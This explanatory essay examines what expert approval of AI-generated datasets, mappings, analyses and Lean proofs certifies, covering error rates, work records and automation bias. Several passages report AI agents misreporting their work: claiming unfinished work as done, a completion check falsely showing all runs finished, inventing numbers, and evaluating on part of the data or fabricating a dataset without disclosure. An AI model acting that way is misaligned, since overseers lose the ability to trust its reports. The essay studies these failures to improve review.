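# What expert sign-off on model-generated research artifacts certifies

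## What an expert's approval can mean

Expert sign-off is a named specialist's recorded approval of a piece of work after some review. Engineers sign drawings, and auditors sign opinions on company accounts. Research teams now apply the practice to work done mostly by AI models, usually large language models (systems trained on text that can also write code and run tools). A specialist approves the result before others use it. The volume can be far greater than specialists are used to. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, cite the 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time.

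How much a later user can learn from an expert's approval depends on what the expert meant by it and how many of the mistakes the expert could find.

### Datasets, mappings and analyses

A research artifact is a product of research that others build on, commonly a dataset, mapping or analysis. The expert becomes involved at a slightly different stage for each.

*Delulu* (2026) presents a dataset for testing whether software can spot code in which a model has invented something. A program first ran each machine-generated sample to check that it failed in the expected way. Three experts with professional programming experience then reviewed the 1,957 that did. They accepted 1,744 unchanged, edited 207 and rejected 6.

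For their study of doctoral admissions, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David, Card and colleagues (2026) needed a table that mapped the 791 subject names of applicants' earlier degrees to 254 research specialties. They prompted the model Claude Opus 4.8 to match each name to one or two specialties. Nicholas David, one of the authors, then examined every match and revised those that looked implausible or too coarse. Results for about 170,000 applications depend on the table. The authors published it in full, but their account of the review does not include the number of rows David changed.

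*Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system of that name that runs analyses and writes up its findings. Scientists then mark a sample of its statements as supported or refuted. An expert reviewing an analysis often reads a finished text, which may not match the data, code and statistical choices behind it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) gathers evidence of such mismatches. In one case, outside evaluators of a system called the AI Scientist found invented numbers in its manuscripts, as well as experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

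### A table with 100 wrong rows

Suppose that a model reads 2,000 incident reports and assigns each one a cause from a list, and 100 of the assignments are wrong. An expert reads every row of the resulting table and corrects 35 of the errors. The expert may have missed the others partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The team then publishes the table with the note "expert reviewed", which is true even though 65 rows are still wrong.

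These terms describe the review:

- The error rate before review is the share of items that are wrong when the reviewer receives them: 100 of 2,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches: 35 of 100, or 35%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that a reviewer wrongly marks as errors: in this case, none of 1,900.
- The remaining error rate is the share of items still wrong after review and correction: 65 of 2,000, or 3.25%.

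If *e* is the error rate before review and *s* is the expert's sensitivity, the error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *s*), or 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325. This formula holds only if the expert fixes every error they catch and doesn't make any correct row wrong. An expert with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 19 correct rows. If the expert replaced the cause in each of those rows with a wrong one, 84 rows would be wrong after review, or 4.2%.

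The rates also depend on what counts as an item. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a model drafted 13-field records about research papers, and the authors checked the drafts against the papers. They changed at least one field in 31 of 68 records (46%). The 68 records hold 884 values, so if each of the 31 records had only one change, 3.5% of the values would have changed. The authors kept no log of changes to individual fields, so they warn readers against treating 31 of 68 as an error rate for single values.

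In the incident example, the team that publishes the table knows only the 2,000 and the 35. A table with 35 errors and a perfect reviewer could produce 35 corrections, but so could a table with 350 errors and a reviewer who catches one in ten. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the reviewer, and one way to do that is to plant known errors in the material under review. *DeepFact* (2026) did this with PhD-level specialists who were checking claims in research reports. It introduced errors into some claims, hid them among the rest, and scored the specialists on the altered claims.

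The 2,000-row table is invented, but the task is real. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker in which a language model has classified 1,600 reported AI incidents by cause, harm and other features. The project had used spot-checks to improve the tool, but said it had not yet completed a systematic validation. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that followed, in which two experts classified ten incidents independently, then settled their differences to produce reference answers. All eight models tested agreed with the reference answers on cause more often than the two experts had agreed with each other.

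The experts' agreement with one another was low in places. On the severity of harm it was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts differ this much, it is unclear which rows are wrong. This difficulty doesn't arise in the invented table, because every report in it has one right cause.

### Four things a signer may assert

The expert who signs the incident table may be accepting responsibility for any errors in it. According to *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), scientific authorship requires identifiable humans who accept accountability for the claims they present. A person can accept accountability without having read a single row, so *Research with AI Agents* (2026) adds that only people who are able to check the work can bear responsibility for it. Even when the signer meets that condition, the reader learns who is answerable but not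 how many rows are wrong.

Approval can also mean only that a procedure took place, for instance that a person with certain qualifications read all 2,000 rows. CODECHECK, a scheme for checking the code behind scientific papers, makes this limit explicit in its first principle, which is that codecheckers "record but don't investigate or fix".

European law combines responsibility with procedure. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) explains when publishers may leave the AI label off a machine-written text on a matter of public interest. A human must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, at a minimum by checking facts. Cursory approval does not count, and any substantive AI edit after sign-off voids the exemption.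 But the conditions include no limit on errors, so a publisher could meet all of them with a reviewer who catches 35% of the mistakes.

The signer may also mean "I looked this closely and found nothing wrong". The expert in the example can honestly say this of the corrected table, because the expert did not see any of the 65 remaining errors. The statement's value depends on how thorough the search was. Reading down a column of causes is a much weaker test than opening the report behind each row. Two American states have written this meaning into law. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5*, an engineer who uses the word "certify" expresses a professional opinion and gives no warranty or guarantee. The Arizona Legislature's *32-151. Certify; certification* applies the same rule to people and firms registered with a state board.

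A clean review also covers only the kind of error the reviewer was looking for. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data on four research questions and came to opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. They did not know which persona was behind an analysis or that an AI had produced it. They found analyses on both sides free of major methodological errors. Approving the method was justified on each side, so a reader could not use the approval to decide which conclusion to believe. Eigner and colleagues make a similar distinction for software checks. When a program accepts a formal proof, it has verified the formal statement it received, which may differ from what the author wrote.

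For someone who wants to calculate with the table, the most useful assertion is that its error rate is below a stated figure, but this also takes the most work to support. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) illustrates the work involved. An automatic verifier had accepted 14,274 claims from AI answers to medical questions. Experts working blind checked 100 of these and found 5 wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

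The sample included a disproportionate number of claims that a second AI judge had disputed, and those were wrong far more often than randomly drawn ones (27.3% against 2.2%). After adjusting for this, the authors estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 claims. The 95% confidence interval is wide because the sample was small, running from 0.7% to 6.7%, or perhaps as many as 963 claims. The estimate also assumes that the experts judged the 100 claims correctly, so if they missed any errors, the true figure would be higher.

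### How readers take a signature

Financial auditing offers the largest body of evidence on how the public understands a professional's signature. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view, without material mistakes. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), ACCA, a global accountancy body, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries and asked them to choose the correct description of an auditor's role from four options. Only 34% chose correctly, ranging from 25% in the United Kingdom to 48% in Greece. In one of the wrong options, the auditor verifies that the accounts contain no mistakes at all. About 55% of respondents also believed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly.

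Researchers show a similar habit with a procedure, peer review. Those surveyed for *Researcher Perspectives on Publication and Peer Review of Data* trusted peer review and use in a research paper more than any other signs that a dataset was good. But the authors concluded that researchers have no clear idea what quality control to expect from published data. One respondent, who had never come across peer review of a dataset, wrote, "I don't know what it means". In *Do peer review models affect clinicians' trust in journals?*, 152 of 178 junior doctors (85%) named checking that the research "has been conducted correctly" as an important purpose of peer review. A referee who sees only a manuscript cannot easily check this.

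Experiments with labels on AI output are less clear. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) gave commenters an average trust rating of 3.69 under a "Human" label, 3.06 under "AI+Human" and 2.93 under "AI", with overlapping confidence intervals for the last two. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. Participants rated advice attributed to an AI and a physician together as no more reliable than advice attributed to an AI alone, and rated both below advice attributed to a physician. Adding a human name to AI work therefore does not necessarily increase trust, at least among members of the public reading a short medical exchange.

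Nobody in these studies was deciding whether to build on a model-made table. We can only infer from auditing and peer review that people making that decision would also read too much into an expert's approval, but the inference is fairly strong because the note "expert reviewed" gets its authority from the same institutions. A user who takes the note to mean that fewer than 1% of rows are wrong would expect fewer than 20 bad rows in the incident table, but it has 65.

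### What sign-off offers besides caught errors

A signature still has some value when the review has low sensitivity, because users who find a strange row know whom to ask, and somebody has a duty to correct it. The European Commission asks publishers to put the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility where readers can easily find them.

Sign-off can also deter careless work. *Research with AI Agents* relays an argument by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that assigning responsibility to people creates an incentive. A team that expects an expert to review and sign its table has a reason to test its instructions to the model and clean up the output first, which would reduce the errors before review. If the prospect of review led the team to deliver 60 wrong rows instead of 100, the same expert, still catching 35%, would miss 39.

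This kind of deterrence depends on the team believing that the review is real. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues, without data of its own, that when institutions have too much to review, their reviewers keep approving submissions at the usual rate but examine them less and less, passing them in batches or judging them by the submitter's reputation. To outsiders, the institution still appears to work as before.

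Experts also bring knowledge that nobody has written down. Some questions about an artifact can't be answered from the files because they depend on what somebody meant. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a printed decimal, which may be exact or rounded. A claim can be true on one reading and false on the other, and they leave the choice to the person responsible for the claim. In the incident table, a specialist might know that one agency writes "software fault" for anything it has not yet explained, and so might reclassify a group of rows that look correct to everyone else. Planted errors are a poor way to measure this contribution because whoever plants an error must already know the right answer.

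## Stating what is to be certified and giving the expert the work record

An expert asked to "check" the incident table must first decide what would count as an error. A row may give a cause that contradicts the incident report, or one that fits the report but breaks the project's definitions. The table may also omit a report, which nobody could discover by reading only its rows.

A team can settle in advance what an expert's sign-off certifies by splitting the artifact into separate claims and giving the expert whatever could prove each one wrong. Much of that material is in the work record, meaning the code, logs, intermediate files and sources behind the artifact.

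### Nine claims and the evidence for each

| Artifact | Claim | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Each entry is faithful to its source | The source itself, open at the relevant passage |
| Dataset | Each entry follows the project's definitions | The written definitions, with rules for borderline cases |
| Dataset | Nothing that belongs in the dataset is missing | The full collection of sources, and a list of what the team or the model left out |
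| Mapping | The linked entries belong together | The full description of both entries, as well as their names |
| Mapping | The type of link is right (exact, broader or narrower) | A definition of each type, and the neighbouring entries in both classifications |
| Mapping | Entries marked "no match" have none | The whole target classification, in searchable form |
| Analysis | Each number traces to a recorded output | The output files, and a note of which run produced each number |
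| Analysis | The code carries out the method in the text | The code, its settings, the logs and the original plan |
| Analysis | The conclusion follows from the results | All the results, including those that the text omits |

In one report from the invented incident table, a pump controller restarted after a software update, no alarm sounded, and an operator then switched the pump on by hand and flooded a room. The model entered "operator error" as the cause. The report describes the operator's action, so the entry is faithful to its source. But if the project defines the cause as the earliest event in the chain, the right entry is "software fault". Without that definition, each expert would have to make one up, and their definitions might differ.

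To check that the table is complete, the expert has to pick reports from the original collection and look for them in the table. Suppose the collection held 2,100 reports and the model skipped 100 that were poor scans. All 2,000 rows could be correct, but a count of incidents from the table would still be wrong.

Experts reviewing mappings have the same blind spot. In the admissions study, the 791 subject names and 254 specialties make 200,914 possible pairs, of which the model proposed at most 1,582 (two per name). A reviewer who looks only at those sees less than 1% of the possibilities, and can reject a bad match without noticing that a better one was available. Checking a "no match" entry is harder because the expert has to search the whole target list for something that may go by another name. For example, "sabotage" has a match if the other classification contains "malicious interference".

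The type of link matters to anyone who converts figures from one classification to the other. Suppose "software fault" in one list covers both defective code and wrong settings, while the other list has separate entries for the two. A link from "software fault" to "defective code" is reasonable if the mapping marks the target as narrower. If the mapping marks the link as exact, a user with 300 software faults, 120 of them due to wrong settings, will report 300 cases of defective code instead of 180. The team also has to write down whether "narrower" describes the source or the target, because an expert who reads it the other way round will approve every reversed link.

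Suppose an analysis contains the sentence "software faults rose from 12% of incidents in 2024 to 18% in 2025, so software is becoming less reliable". The two percentages should appear in the output of a run on the final table. If the team reports removing duplicate reports, the code should contain a step that does so, and the logs should show that the step ran. Even if all of this is in order, the conclusion could be wrong, for example because an agency that investigates mostly software joined the reporting scheme in 2025. An expert might already know that, or see it in a breakdown by agency if the team supplies one.

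### What 135 finished papers left out

Claims about an analysis are the hardest to check from the finished paper, because it contains only what its author chose to include. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far papers by AI agents depart from the work behind them. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents (AI models that can run code and work for hours unaided) each attempted all 15. For each follow-up, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and had to submit its own code and logs with the new paper.

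These problems have no known answers, so the researchers could not grade the papers against a solution. Instead, they asked each scientist what conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent turned the replies into draft rubrics, lists of narrow questions about a submission. The scientists corrected the drafts, making 112 edits. The agents being tested saw the conditions in advance.

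The questions are grouped into three gates, and a submission passes a gate only if it satisfies every question in it. The integrity gate covers whether the submission is trustworthy at all, for instance whether its numbers trace to the logs. The completeness gate covers the required files and contents, and the sufficiency gate covers the scientist's own standard for success. The model GPT-6 Astra judged each submission by examining its paper, code and logs four times, and a question counted as satisfied if at least three of the four runs agreed.

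Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. None from the other six agents passed. One submission was complete, and none met the scientists' standard. Among the 114 that failed the integrity gate, the most common problems, often overlapping, were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims to have finished work that the agent had not done (68).

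The all-or-nothing rule accounts for some of this. If a submission could fail up to 10% of the integrity questions and still pass, the total would rise from 21 to 31. All 31 would still come from the same three agents, and the other six would still have no passing submissions.

One of the failures shows why the expert needs the original plan. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. It then used the script's list to write a program that checked whether all the experiments had finished. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the four experiments at the other size had never started. An expert given the paper and this completion report would see the omission only by comparing them with the plan. Of the agents' 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan or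 separate logs for each training run.

The reliability of the judge's verdicts is less certain. Lee and colleagues gave experts who had written the original papers three anonymous AI-written follow-ups each and compared their opinions with the rubric results. The judge agreed with all 41 expert judgements on whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. The experts also listed 133 weaknesses that they would raise as journal reviewers. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the experts on 83% of those covered. But the experts were not asked whether the papers matched their logs, so this comparison is better evidence for the scientific verdicts than for the integrity verdicts.

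### Numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* released its judgements and the agents' files, which let other researchers look at what had gone wrong. *Beyond fabrication* breaks the integrity verdicts down by type of question. The judge gave failing verdicts on 52% of the questions about whether the code matched the paper, 38% of those about whether numbers were traceable, and only 1% of those about whether an agent had typed results directly into its code. Typical failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

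The authors then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. The authors found no source for the remaining 6. The sample overrepresented easily traced claims, so 53 unsupported results out of 211 is not an estimate of how often such papers are wrong. After adjusting for the sampling, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from a different experiment, measure or run.

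| Type of error | What the paper reported | What the files contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from another run |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | That score for the method it was meant to improve on |
| Wrong averaging | A mean over three runs | The value from a single run |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the model |
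| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value from a configuration file |

A reviewer who only checks that each number appears in the files would miss nearly all of these errors. In the paper's samples, that check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Large projects produce so many values that almost any figure occurs somewhere, and one agent's files contained 0.1000 in 24 places. The expert therefore needs a pointer from each number to a specific line of a specific file, with a label that identifies the run and the quantity.

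Where no such pointers exist, software can reconstruct some of them. One checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. It also tries slightly different values to test whether they would match equally well by chance. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it left uncertified were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). An expert could use such a checker to decide which numbers to trace by hand, but shouldn't treat an uncertified number as wrong. A language model given the same evidence identified far more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

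Two of the study's authors did the labelling, and all the papers come from one benchmark. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 15 labels stayed the same. The other five all changed towards "wrong source", so the original labelling may have been somewhat lenient towards the agents.

The figure of 21 passes may depend on the judge. In the follow-up, the authors also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics, and it passed 12 on integrity where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges ran in different software, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models, and nobody has checked which judge is closer to an expert's verdict. Both found that most papers by most agents had integrity problems. A team that quotes a pass rate should name the judge that produced it.

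### The same audit with and without the files

If the work record is what exposes these problems, an auditor should do better with it than without it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested this on the output of two systems that carry out machine-learning research from hypothesis to finished paper. Their auditor was a language model, which they instructed to look for five specific faults:

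- choosing easy or convenient tests for a new method
- letting information from the test data leak into training
- misusing measures of performance
- picking which experiments to report after seeing how they did on the test data
- replacing or cutting down the supplied data without disclosing it

Half of the examples contained a fault, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The auditor's accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

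The research systems produced some of the faults unprompted. In a 2025 preprint, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether a system would cheat by looking at test data. They gave it a task with deliberately wrong labels, which capped its expected accuracy at 70%. In one run, the system reported 71%, and the code showed that it had evaluated its method on only part of the supplied data. In another run, it made up a dataset to speed up prototyping, according to its logs. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed the change, so even an expert reading only the papers would have had no evidence of it.

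This explains the poor result for manuscripts better than any weakness in the auditor, so the finding probably carries over to human reviewers. The 81.5% figure is less likely to, because the auditor knew which five faults to look for and the researchers had created some of the examples by altering otherwise clean work, including all the cases of data leakage and misused measures. A specialist with an afternoon and several thousand lines of logs might do better or worse. Even under these favourable conditions, the auditor was wrong in nearly one case in five, and it could not have found a fault that left no trace in the record.

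### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematics offers a much stronger kind of record. People and AI systems can write full proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and assumptions. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, lists several very large proofs that AI agents formalized in Lean in 2026, including Fermat's Last Theorem. When the kernel accepts a proof, an expert doesn't need to check whether the conclusion follows, but still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

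Guu illustrates the problem with an invented library that contains a property called IsPrime. A reader would assume that it holds for ordinary prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. The library in fact defines IsPrime(*p*) as "*p* is prime and *p* is greater than 3". It also contains this theorem:

*If IsPrime(p), then p leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6.*

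The proof goes through the possible remainders, from 0 to 5. If the remainder is 0, 2 or 4, then *p* is even, but the only even prime is 2, which the definition excludes. If the remainder is 3, then 3 divides *p*, but the only such prime is 3, which the definition also excludes. That leaves 1 and 5, so the theorem is true and Lean would accept the proof.

The theorem is false under the ordinary meaning of "prime", though, because 2 leaves a remainder of 2 and 3 leaves a remainder of 3. Nobody could apply it to 2 inside Lean, since they would first have to prove IsPrime(2), which is impossible under the library's definition. The mistake happens when someone reads the theorem and uses it outside Lean, perhaps to write a program that discards every number with the wrong remainder and so loses two primes. An expert could catch it by reading the definition or by trying the theorem on the first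 few primes.

Similar slips occur in real projects, where they are harder to see. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a library of statistical theory. The theorem concerns a sequence of random amounts, such as a gambler's winnings in successive rounds of a fair game. In the source, the winnings from each round have an expected value of zero beforehand and become known only after the round. An early formal version required them to be known before the round. An amount that is already known and has an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to a gambler who never wins or loses anything, and a proof of it would be valid but useless. The project's developers later repaired the definition.

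Qiu and colleagues collected 197 such statements from 18 Lean projects, compared each with the mathematics it was supposed to express, and judged 110 to be misaligned. That proportion doesn't show how common misalignment is, because they had searched the projects' histories for likely errors. The statements can still be used to test whether AI models can take over the comparison. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the reference labels 82.7% of the time and disagreed on about 34 of the 197 statements. Some of the labels may be wrong, because another model proposed them and a person decided only the cases it marked as uncertain.

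#### What to put in front of the mathematician

How much an expert has to read depends on the theorem. Guu points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so an expert can inspect it quickly however long the proof is. The Moonshine Conjecture links the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, to a function from a distant part of mathematics. Its formal statement takes up only a few lines, but each symbol stands for a construction from one of two large libraries. To approve the statement, an expert has to confirm that the object called "MonsterGroup" really is the Monster, and check every other symbol in the same way.

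Software can narrow down what a person should read by following the definitions that a statement depends on and leaving out items used only in its proof. Qiu and colleagues cite a project on Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement) in which such a tool reduced 227 linked items to 14.

The expert then needs a way to compare the formal statement with the original. *AIProver* (2026) includes a checklist that was written as an instruction to an AI model but would suit a human reviewer just as well. The reviewer goes through the informal theorem clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that corresponds to each object, assumption, quantifier (such as "for every" or "there exists") and conclusion. The reviewer then checks whether the formal statement contains anything that the informal one does not, such as an extra assumption. This second check is the one that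 would catch the hidden "greater than 3" in the IsPrime example, provided the reviewer has expanded the definition.

This comparison should come before anyone tries to prove the statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of building another library of statistical theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI agent working on them. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve. That works if the curve is highest at the edge that sets the rectangle's height, but this curve could rise and fall. When the agent could not complete the proofs, it kept restructuring them more and more drastically. A person eventually found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The authors recommend human review of every target statement before proof attempts begin, and rechecking the statement whenever a proof can't be completed.

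#### The written proof is a separate artifact

AI-generated mathematics often comes as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for the computer to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof establishes only the formal theorem, not the correctness of the accompanying paper.

Researchers gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a faulty proof. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the faulty factorisation equals −1. When the researchers asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without being told to, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would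 have approved a faulty one.

A written proof can also differ from its Lean code in a major result. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time, and Lean has confirmed the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that some intermediate steps differ. In one step, the paper controls a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not argue that the paper's version is wrong, and the blow-up theorem stands either way. But Lean has not checked that version, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the step from the paper needs an expert to approve the written argument.

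OpenAI disclosed a gap of this kind in another of its results. Qiu and colleagues report that the paper concerns two-dimensional objects, but the Lean version omits that requirement, and OpenAI says so in the notes accompanying the code. A reviewer with those notes can go straight to the difference and decide whether it matters.

An approval of definitions also applies only to the version the expert read. To join the two libraries behind the Moonshine result, Guu's project first had to move one of them to newer versions of Lean and its main mathematical library. Such an update can change what a definition means while every proof still passes, so the sign-off needs to identify the exact versions of the code and its dependencies.

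## Showing or hiding the model's answer: automation bias and anchoring

An expert can misjudge the cause of the pump room flood even with the full incident report open. If "operator error" is already entered in the row, the expert will probably look for the operator's mistake, find it and move on. An expert who starts from an empty row has to work out what happened first, and is more likely to notice the software update.

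Anchoring occurs when seeing a suggested answer pulls a person's judgement towards it. It contributes to automation bias. A team can prevent anchoring by hiding the model's answer, but the expert then loses any help the answer would have given. The choice depends on whether the team mainly wants to improve the table or to measure the existing one more accurately.

### From suggestion to approval

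A suggestion narrows what the reviewer looks for. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that rejecting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that it has shifted one's view of the whole problem. An expert might change the model's suggested cause from "operator error" to "inadequate training" and never think about the software.

Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing. The expert can accept the entry by leaving the row alone, but overruling it means finding the passage that contradicts it, choosing another cause and perhaps defending the choice to the team. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check. Linking each row to the relevant part of the report should therefore make experts more willing to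 disagree.

A model's good track record lowers the expert's vigilance. If 5% of the rows are wrong, an expert who opens every report finds nothing to correct in 19 out of 20, and after an hour a quick glance may seem enough. This trust is reasonable because the model is usually right, but it makes the few wrong rows easier to miss.

### Accepting a wrong answer

A person makes a commission error when they abandon a correct judgement for an incorrect cue from a machine, and an omission error when they miss something the machine failed to flag. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit the distinction to Mosier and colleagues.

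*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often experts go along with wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

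| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct, and experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. A team that tested its reviewers on mostly correct output could therefore hardly tell a veteran from a novice. Even the veterans categorized fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. An expert who did equally well on the incident table would correct about 45 of its 100 errors, and one who performed like the inexperienced group would correct about 20.

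These rates may not carry over to other work. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not compare the results with radiologists reading without AI, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The high error rate could have skewed the results in either direction. For example, it may have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case they would do worse with a system that is rarely wrong.

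In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). On scans with these false findings, the very experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without AI. The inexperienced readers did so in 19 readings without AI and 7 with it. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful reader in the very experienced group could account for much of the difference.

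Wrong advice from a language model also misleads physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

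That difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians could ignore the recommendations and use other sources, much as an expert with the source files can check them or just accept the model's entry.

### Missing what the model left out

Omission errors are harder to study because the reviewer sees no wrong answer to accept or reject. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured them in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking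 showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often.

The same readers coped better with false marks. On 14 images where the system had marked something harmless, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would suggest the opposite. The marks carried scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the marks scored 35% and 10%. Six of ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but two did with it.

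A team risks omission errors if it has the model flag "uncertain" rows and sends the expert to those first. The expert will probably check the unflagged rows less closely, and any errors the model made with confidence will be among them.

A model's list of options can have gaps too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked from the transcripts alone, and two also had a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. The pair with GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and ended up with 12, while the other pair ended up with 27.

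All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these did not appear in the model's list in any form, including civil society advocacy, which by the authors' measure covered 16.4% of that set of interviews. Four people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but an expert who had only approved the model's list could easily have signed off on a study of Indian AI policy that left out civil society.

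### Agreement that comes from the suggestion

Teams often treat agreement between experts as a sign that their labels are right. That inference depends on the experts reaching their labels independently, and showing them all the same suggestion undermines it.

Suppose 200 of the incident reports are ambiguous between two causes, and an expert working alone is equally likely to pick either one. Two such experts would agree on half of the reports, or 100. The team now shows both experts the model's choice. Each accepts it without further thought 80% of the time and otherwise picks as before, so each picks the model's choice 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). They now agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the reports, or 164, even though the reports are just as ambiguous. If the team scores the model against one expert's labels, the model's apparent accuracy also rises, from 50% to 90%.

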